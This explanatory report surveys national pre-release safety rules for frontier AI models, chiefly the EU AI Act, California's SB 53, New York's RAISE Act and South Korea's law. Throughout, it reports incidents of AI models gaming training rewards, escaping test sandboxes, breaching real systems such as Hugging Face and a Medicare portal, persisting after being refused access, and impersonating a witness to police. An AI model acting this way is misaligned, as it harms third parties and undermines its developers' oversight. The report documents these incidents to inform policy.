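# National Positions on Safety Rules Before the Release of Frontier AI Models

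## What pre-release rules are

A pre-release rule is any requirement that a developer must meet before offering an AI model to others. Governments aim these rules mainly at frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time, such as those that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build. The lightest rules require a company to publish a document, while the heaviest would keep a model off the market until an authority permits its release.

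As of December 2026, governments disagree about which pre-release rules to adopt, if any. The European Union imposes legal duties on developers before they sell a model. China requires a state assessment before a service opens to the public. The US federal government and the United Kingdom rely mostly on agreements with companies that let official bodies test their models. India and Japan have put innovation first. Australia, which has no frontier developer, announced mandatory safeguards in November 2026.

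### From training to release

A model goes through months of work before the public can use it, and a rule can apply at any point during that work. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is a well-documented example.

The developer first trains the model on a very large body of text, then puts it through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automated system scores the attempts, and training reinforces whatever earned points. In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed that Mythos Preview had begun to game the scoring, for instance by adding excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Governments can act at this stage by requiring notice of large training runs or setting security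 standards for the computers that hold the model.

Companies start using their models internally well before release. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the weeks before the announcement, the company's staff used Mythos Preview to find thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Rules for this stage can cover monitoring, security and incident reporting.

Testing overlaps with internal use. Evaluators often remove the safeguards that would ship with the product to find out what the underlying model can do. Metz's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* describes one such test, in which a researcher urged an early version of Mythos to escape from a sandbox, an isolated computer, and send a message. The model did so, then went further and gained broad internet access. A rule at this stage can set who does the testing, how early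 it happens and who sees the results.

A company can release a model to a few partners, sell access over the internet, or publish the model's parameters for anyone to download, which makes it an open-weight model. The company can switch off a service, but it cannot recall downloaded copies. Lawmakers therefore have to decide which moment counts as release. The EU's AI Act ties many of its duties to "placing on the market", the first time a developer makes a model available in the Union. A duty that begins only at release does not cover a model the company keeps internal.

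### Six forms of rule

From the weakest to the strongest, a rule can require a developer to do the following:

1. Publish a safety framework, a written plan for identifying severe risks and deciding which safeguards they require. California has required one from the largest frontier developers since January 2026.
2. Assess the model itself and file a report. Developers that follow the EU's code of practice report on their most capable models to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the rules.
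3. Admit an outside evaluator. Australia's government announced on November 10, 2026 that it would make independent evaluation of frontier models mandatory, as The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) reported.
4. Submit to government testing. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give early access to models to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
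5. Obtain approval. In China a chatbot that could sway public opinion needs a security assessment and registration before it opens to the public.
6. Refrain altogether. A bill that Alex Sobel, a British member of parliament, introduced in September 2026 would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence, according to Mondaq (2026).

The rules are ordered by how much of the release decision they take away from the developer. A company that writes its own framework sets its own limits and judges whether it has kept to them. Outside evaluation lets someone else see the evidence, an approval regime gives someone else the decision, and a ban removes the decision entirely. The order does not reflect how strongly the rules are enforced. A publication duty backed by fines may constrain a company more than an arrangement with government testers that the company can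 end at will.

Whether a developer has to follow a rule is a separate question from whether the rule can stop a release. California's publication duty is mandatory, but no official can block a model because of what the published framework contains. Anthropic, by contrast, voluntarily kept Mythos Preview from general sale. Governments can sometimes hold back a release by asking. In June 2026 Anthropic's later model Mythos 5 had a controlled release after the US government intervened over security, and President Trump reportedly asked OpenAI to delay launches. *US Government Restricts Release of Advanced AI Models Over Cybersecurity Concerns* (OECD, 2026) lists both episodes. Such requests are not binding, but a company that needs the government's goodwill may find them hard to refuse.

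China's assessment is mandatory and can stop a launch. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on September 29, 2026, is not mandatory and cannot stop a launch ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The signatories accepted that companies with frontier models should have four layers of control: internal monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirement and that Trump called it morally binding. Australia's plan shows why it matters to ask separately whether an evaluation is mandatory and whether a government can keep a model out after a bad result.

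Many of these rules are precautionary regulation, which acts before harm is proven and puts some of the burden of showing safety on the developer. Under criminal law, by contrast, prosecutors must prove an intrusion into a computer system after it has happened. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, argued in September 2026 that policymakers should consider enforcing such laws before turning to new ones, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

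Safety rules in older industries vary in how precautionary they are. In the United States, a drug company must satisfy the regulator before it sells a medicine, while a carmaker certifies its own vehicles and the regulator can order a recall later. For AI models, the difference matters most when test results are inconclusive, because an approval regime then keeps the model off the market, while a publication rule lets the company release it.

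### Compute thresholds

Any of these rules needs a way to pick out the models it covers. Most frontier laws use a compute threshold, a quantity of training computation above which the rule applies. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step on numbers with a fractional part. A common estimate of the total is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the word fragments in its training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. That gives 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ that California uses.

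Computation thresholds appeal to regulators because a developer can estimate a model's training computation before training starts, when there is no model to test. A high threshold also spares universities and small companies, and some legislatures add a revenue test for the same purpose. But capability depends on more than computation. Better methods let later developers reach the same capability with less computation, and a small model trained on the outputs of a stronger one can gain some of its skill. Models of similar size can also differ in capability. In 2026, OpenAI described one of its unreleased research models as comparable in scale to its GPT‑5.6 Sol and, by Metz's account, as more capable. A threshold is best understood as a first filter for choosing which models an authority should examine, since it does not establish whether a model is dangerous.

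### From Bletchley to Paris

Governments took their first official steps toward checking models before release in the autumn of 2023. On October 30, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the federal government, describe the training run and the model's security, and hand over the results of their safety tests. These requirements were mandatory, but the order gave no official the power to block a release.

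Two days later, the British government opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration recognizing that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. A smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading companies that governments should take part in testing new models before and after release. Britain and the United States each set up an institute to do this testing.

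At the follow-up summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including firms from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. On paper, this went further than Biden's order because it included a commitment to stop, but each company set its own limits and no government could enforce them.

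Political support then weakened. Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. At the Paris summit three weeks later, the organizers put investment and adoption first, and Vice President JD Vance told delegates he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the closing statement. Within days the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and that June the United States turned its own institute into CAISI.

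### The events of 2026

Mythos Preview renewed attention to safety before release. When Anthropic announced the model on April 7, 2026, it said it did not plan to make it generally available. Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, received access for defensive security work, as did more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic explained that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and had already found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser. The company wanted better safeguards before any wide release of models this capable. It also wanted to give defenders a head start because it expected other developers to reach the same level soon. On October 6, it widened access through three tiers for vetted security professionals, which by then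 included the later Mythos 5.1.

On June 18, an OpenAI agent, a model carrying out a multi-step task on its own, gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. OpenAI discovered this in August and notified the Australian government on September 10, almost three months after the breach, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026). The notice went to a general inbox that officials checked once a day, the newspaper reported. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24.

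The harm was small. The portal held aggregate figures on health care use, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Ministers were angry that OpenAI was slow to disclose the breach and that the agent had persisted after the site refused it access. A news agency reported that the breach happened during training, while an OpenAI statement quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents breached Medicare systems* referred to an internal evaluation. OpenAI is better placed to know, and in both accounts the agent was working for OpenAI, not a customer. Australia set up a task force to investigate the breach, including whether it involved a criminal offense.

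The most serious breach came in July, when models running with reduced safeguards in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on July 16, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI's staff connected the two on July 20, and the company disclosed its part the next day. It published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), on August 26. The models had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and taken a limited amount of private data. An OpenAI team had noticed some unauthorized internet access as early as late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

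The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule triggered by release would not have covered it. GPT‑5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", and two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behavior on the same day as the company's report. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that by August 18 OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for deployment and was keeping its largest planned run on hold. The company chose to pause, and did so well before any release.

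OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and reported on July 30 that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organizations, in incidents dating back to April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration at an outside testing company had left them connected. Neither of the two organizations Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. In one case an older model, Opus 4.7, continued its attack after recognizing that the target was real, while in another a newer research model stopped.

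Anthropic at first judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their tendency to act as their developers intend. By August 31 it had partly revised that view and also named two alignment problems. The models had explained away signs that the systems were real, and they had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. Anthropic had also paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models until its partners adopted stricter precautions. On August 4, UK AISI had reported that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which testers had deliberately given it internet access. A wider search of Anthropic's records brought the number of incidents at the outside testing company to four, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models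 that reached the open internet*. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in the same period.

These disclosures were part of the background to a Finnish and Norwegian call for control of frontier models, which more than 20 countries, including Australia and Singapore, backed on September 21. Anthropic disclosed more incidents on October 9, reporting that Claude had taken unintended actions on outside websites, some of which belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. In one case, a Claude model posed as a possible witness and sent the Philadelphia police a tip about a homicide. Anthropic considered these cases less severe than the earlier ones. Although the White House had signed a non-binding accord ten days before, its officials now told AI companies that they must notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving their models, Ghaffary reported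 in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*.

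## The European Union: legal duties before sale

A company that wants to sell a frontier model in the European Union must assess the model's risks, reduce them and keep evidence that it did so. These duties come from the AI Act, which became law in August 2024 and binds any developer that places a model on the Union market, wherever it is based. The developer decides when to release the model and does not need an authority's approval, but the European Commission, the Union's executive, can demand the evidence, request changes and impose fines.

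### The Union's reasons

When enforcement began in August 2026, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said that the most advanced models "create risks on an entirely new scale". She argued that the Act gives innovators legal certainty while protecting the public, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. In October she said that pressure from rivals may lead companies to launch products they have not tested enough, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. If she is right about the pressure, a company that tests for longer risks losing customers to one that does not, and a rule that binds both reduces that risk.

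According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, existing laws give some protection but do not address problems specific to AI, such as the difficulty of finding out why a system made a decision.

The Union also wants uniform rules across its single market. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the EU treaty, which allows legislation that harmonizes national laws so that goods and services can move freely. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the Act, has the same basis. A developer therefore has one set of duties instead of 27 and, for general-purpose models, one regulator. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) contrasts this with EU data protection law, which 27 national authorities enforce unevenly.

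### From training run to sale

Article 51 of the EU AI Act classes a general-purpose model as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. Systemic risk means large-scale harm, for example to public health or public security, that is specific to the most capable models and can spread through the many products built on one model. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users, and it can change the threshold as the technology changes.

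Under Article 52, the company must then notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. In its guidance, the Commission tells developers to notify it when they know they are developing such a model, so the AI Office can learn of a model months before its launch. The company may argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. It must supply the evidence, and the Commission can reject the argument.

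Some duties apply to general-purpose models of any size. As a rough test, the AI Office counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and can generate language, or images or video from text, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Obligations For GPAI Models Now Applicable*. Article 53 requires technical documentation, information for companies that build products on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. A company outside the Union must appoint a representative in the Union before selling its model there (Article 54). Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements unless the model has systemic risk.

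Our company's model is above 10²⁵ FLOP, so Article 55 adds four further duties:

- **Evaluation.** The developer tests the model with standardized, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. The Act's preamble asks for these tests in particular before the model first goes on the market.
- **Risk mitigation.** The developer assesses and reduces systemic risks that may arise from the model's development, its sale or its use.
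- **Incident reporting.** The developer keeps track of serious incidents and reports them to the AI Office without undue delay, along with possible remedies.
- **Cybersecurity.** The developer protects both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on, so that outsiders cannot steal the parameters.

Article 55 does not specify how much risk is acceptable. For example, a developer whose tests show that a model helps novices with dangerous biology must reduce that risk, but not to any set level.

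### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies much of the detail missing from the AI Act. Independent experts drafted it at the Commission's invitation, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

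A signatory first writes a safety framework. The company must examine at least four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It defines tiers of risk, mainly by what the model can do, and explains which tiers it would find unacceptable. It promises to continue development, sale or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Each developer decides for itself what is acceptable, as with the promises companies made in Seoul in 2024, but here a regulator receives the framework and can question it.

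The framework must also name the people responsible for the risks. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) distinguishes four roles that a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance.

The model report comes closest to a filing before release. It describes the model, its evaluations and its safeguards, and explains why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office must have the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the full version can follow up to 15 business days later, provided that the company promptly sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The Code does not require the company to keep the model off the market while officials read the report,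 so the full version can arrive on launch day or, with the extension, after the public has been using the model for three weeks.

Signatories also agree to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has searched and found nobody qualified. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Act itself obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Her statement goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluation but does not specify who must do it. The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". Once a company knows that its model was involved, it has two days to make a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five on a serious cybersecurity breach and ten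 on a death.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show the Commission that it meets them by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code and explain the gaps. As Christoph notes, the Commission also tells non-signatories there to expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones.

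### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but for the first year the AI Office could only talk with companies about compliance. Its formal powers began on August 2, 2026, though it still prefers to start with informal dialogue.

Article 91 allows the Commission to request a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. If the answers are insufficient, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model directly or through independent experts, with access that can extend to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows evaluators to ask for access to the model's parameters and hosting infrastructure, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission may also require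 the developer to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which could otherwise let the developer work out from their queries what the regulator was looking for.

Under Article 93 the Commission can then ask a company to comply with the documentation duties in Articles 53 and 54. It can ask for measures against a systemic risk only after an evaluation has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern". It can also ask the company to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company can avoid such a request by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding. A company that ignores a request faces a fine.

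Article 101 caps fines at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage sets the cap once turnover passes €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent, 3% would exceed €9 billion by Christoph's estimate. Article 101 also applies the 3% ceiling to companies that withhold information, although Christoph gives a ceiling of 1% for them. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

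Staffing may limit these powers more than the law does. About 40 of the AI Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety before enforcement began, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported that the Commission then added 38 people. Pour Demain, a policy group, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

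### Whether the powers reach an unreleased model

Some press reports went further than the Act. The day after the powers took effect, Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which the Act only partly supports.

Much of the AI Act ties its rules to the moment of sale. Article 2, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to companies "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". It excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Article 3 excludes models in research, development or prototyping from its definition of a general-purpose model until they go on the market, and according to the preamble, developers' obligations should apply once a model is on the market. A company that trains a model purely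 for research and never offers it in Europe therefore has a strong argument that the Commission cannot inspect it.

Other provisions apply earlier. A developer may have to notify the Commission while it is still training the model. Article 55 covers risks that stem from a model's development, and a developer can hardly have evaluation results ready at launch without testing the model beforehand. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission treats a model's life as beginning with the main training run and expects the developer to manage systemic risk from then on.

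The implementing regulation contains the clearest power to stop a launch. Article 5(3) allows the Commission to order urgent interim measures, "including preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", before it opens formal proceedings. The Commission must have initial evidence that the company has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A developer might challenge such an order by arguing that the Commission created this power in a procedural regulation, although the Act itself provides for no interim measures of this kind against general-purpose models. The Court of Justice has not yet had to decide whether the power is valid.

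On the best reading of the Act, the Commission can learn about a model before release and, in an emergency, may be able to block it. It has no general right to test every model first, and companies do not need its consent to launch. If the Commission evaluated an unreleased model under Article 92, it would be relying on its broader view of when the Act starts to apply, which a company could contest.

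### The first inquiries

The Commission made its first formal requests for information in August 2026. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. Mondaq dates the requests to August 29, which cannot be right if Borak reported them on August 26. The Commission asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. In other requests, it asked companies that had published no adequate summary of their training data to provide one and to explain how they comply with copyright law.

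In September a Commission spokesperson said it was high time that developers got their most advanced models under control. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so that it would not have to rely on companies' own accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which relayed a report by the German technology site Heise.

By mid-October the Commission was looking into the summer's escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which raised the question of whether the Act covers models that break out during testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, said that the AI Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient. Constantin (2026) also noted, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*,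 that lawyers disputed how far the Act reaches.

On November 6 the Commission sent both companies more specific questions, asking how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the Union and how the companies had since changed their safety practices. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing. If so, even companies willing to comply with a duty to report incidents will miss some of them.

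The European Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on November 24, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed people, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission had fined neither company, and *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported on December 6 that its only official statement was still that it was assessing the replies.

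Bloomberg's sources also said the Commission might get around the exclusion for research by treating the escapes as a failure to assess risk during internal research. That argument would rely on Article 55's reference to risks from development. It would be hard to apply to the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. The exclusion has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an unplanned escape from a sandbox fits that definition poorly. The Commission would have a stronger case if the model was already on sale in Europe when the incident happened.

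### Dissent, delay and the Omnibus

The Act nearly had no binding rules for these models. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing them. They argued that the danger lay in how people use AI and that the law should regulate those uses. For the models themselves, they wanted codes of conduct and published descriptions of each model, with no sanctions at first. The French and German governments hoped that their domestic developers, Mistral AI and Aleph Alpha, would catch up with the American companies.

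The European Parliament insisted on binding duties. The compromise of December 2023 kept them but reserved the strictest for models with systemic risk, and it set the threshold for that category at a level no European model was then known to exceed. It also let developers use codes of practice to help show compliance. Within days, French President Emmanuel Macron complained that Europe was regulating technology it might no longer produce. All member states nevertheless endorsed the text in February 2024.

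Opposition returned as the duties for general-purpose models approached. In June 2025 Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called for a pause. An industry association whose members include Apple, Google and Meta asked for a delay, and more than 45 European companies, including ASML, Airbus and Mistral AI, proposed a two-year pause. The companies complained partly that the Union was not providing the legal certainty it promises, since the Code of Practice, due on May 2, had still not appeared in early July, a month before the duties began. The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025) reported that they also thought the draft went further than the law. Other critics pointed to AI products that American companies had delayed or withheld in Europe.

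Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, "There is no stopping the clock," according to TechRepublic's *EU Will Not Delay AI Act By Two Years*. The Code came out on July 10, and the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule.

The EU has postponed another part of the Act, the rules for high-risk systems. These are AI systems for sensitive uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and law enforcement, or for safety functions in products such as medical devices. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, made the
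 change and entered into force on July 27, 2026. The rules for sensitive uses now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2, 2028. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), legislators justified the delay by the late arrival of technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

The Omnibus kept the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission's powers over them began on the original date. It also extended the AI Office's remit to AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. One older grace period still gives developers until August 2, 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

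Since the summer's incidents, the Commission has also faced pressure to be stricter. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, several advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. They also objected that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the Union to build the capacity to check them, including those about training compute and evaluation results.

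## Narrower frontier laws: US states, South Korea and Australia

California, New York and South Korea also have laws that bind frontier developers, but these laws cover fewer companies than the EU's and let companies decide more of how they manage risk. All three laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's threshold. Supporters argue that only a handful of companies can build models capable of catastrophic harm, and that those companies know more than any regulator about how to test them. Supporters therefore want the law to require companies to manage their risks and disclose how they do so, but to let them choose which tests to run.

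California's legislators explained their reasons for SB 53, the state's frontier law, in its opening text (GovBuddy, *SB 53*, 2025). They were concerned about AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but did not want to burden smaller companies behind the frontier. Leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. The legislators also accepted that smaller companies' models might become dangerous later and that the state might then need another law.

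Another reason to start with disclosure is the shortage of evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), the Carnegie Endowment think tank's guide to implementing SB 53, describes a dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective rules if they act early or leave the public exposed if they wait. The guide presents the law as a way to collect evidence for later policy.

### California's SB 53

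Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

The law applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a company can cross the threshold by continuing to train an existing model. Most of the duties apply only to "large frontier developers", which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

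SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

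A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework explains how the developer defines dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors and how it protects unreleased models from theft. If the developer materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

The developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model. For smaller frontier developers, the report contains little more than the model's intended uses, restrictions and basic technical facts. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details. The law does not require an official to read the report before launch, and it sets no maximum level of risk for a model.

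SB 53 also covers models that a company uses only internally. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law also bars companies from retaliating against employees who report a serious danger, which matters because the state has few other ways to learn what happens inside a company.

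Companies must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), but few incidents qualify. The theft of a model's parameters or a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to defeat its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, and if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if the models' conduct met the criteria for deception. Ziosi and colleagues write that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

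The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to BillTrack50. The maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold. The EU could fine the same company €15 million.

### What New York's RAISE Act lost

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter than SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) barred large developers from deploying a model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or a model's own criminal conduct. Developers also had to put safeguards in place and keep test records detailed enough for a third party to repeat the tests. The attorney general could seek an injunction, so a court might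 have ordered a company to stop offering a model.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, after legislators agreed to amend it. She objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill did not define an unreasonable risk, so developers would have had to guess what a court would consider unreasonable. Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026.

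The final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), drops the ban on unreasonably risky deployment, the duty to keep test records detailed enough for the tests to be repeated, and the attorney general's express power to seek injunctions. It also cuts the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

The amendments also changed the meaning of "deploy". The original bill counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for training, evaluation or legal compliance, so the ban would have covered dangerous internal use. Deployment now means making a model available to others. The original bill also covered some smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs. Its reportable incidents included a model acting on its own initiative, if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, so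 the summer's escapes might have qualified. New York now uses California's narrower definition of an incident.

Some of the changes broadened the law. The casualty threshold fell from 100 people to more than 50, and smaller frontier developers now have to publish basic reports. The amendments also removed language that would have counted a harm only if it was a probable consequence of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

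New York also gained a dedicated office in its Department of Financial Services that can write further reporting rules and charges its costs to large developers. From January 1, 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is a registration requirement rather than an approval regime, since the company has to give only its identity, owners, addresses and contacts, plus any other information the office requests. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. The state has opened a registration portal, and The Paypers reports that OpenAI and Anthropic must use it.

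According to the same report, a new research center at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, will evaluate advanced models and help the office review companies' frameworks. Illinois's law, SB 315, takes effect on the same day as New York's and goes further by adding independent audits of safety compliance.

### South Korea's high threshold

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Safety duties for frontier systems are one part of the law, whose main purpose is to help the domestic AI industry grow, The Korea Herald reported that week. Kim Kyeong-man, a deputy minister at the science ministry, said the goal was to let people use AI with trust, not to stop its development. The EU and California already had frontier duties in force, although Korean officials described such duties in their law as a world first.

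The duties apply only to systems that meet three conditions, as 김 (2026) explains in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, a ZDNet Korea article. The system's training must have used at least 10²⁶ operations, it must use the most advanced AI technology, and it must raise concern about broad and serious effects on life, physical safety or fundamental rights. The company must identify, assess and reduce risks during development and operation, set up a system for monitoring and responding to incidents, and submit the results to the science minister.

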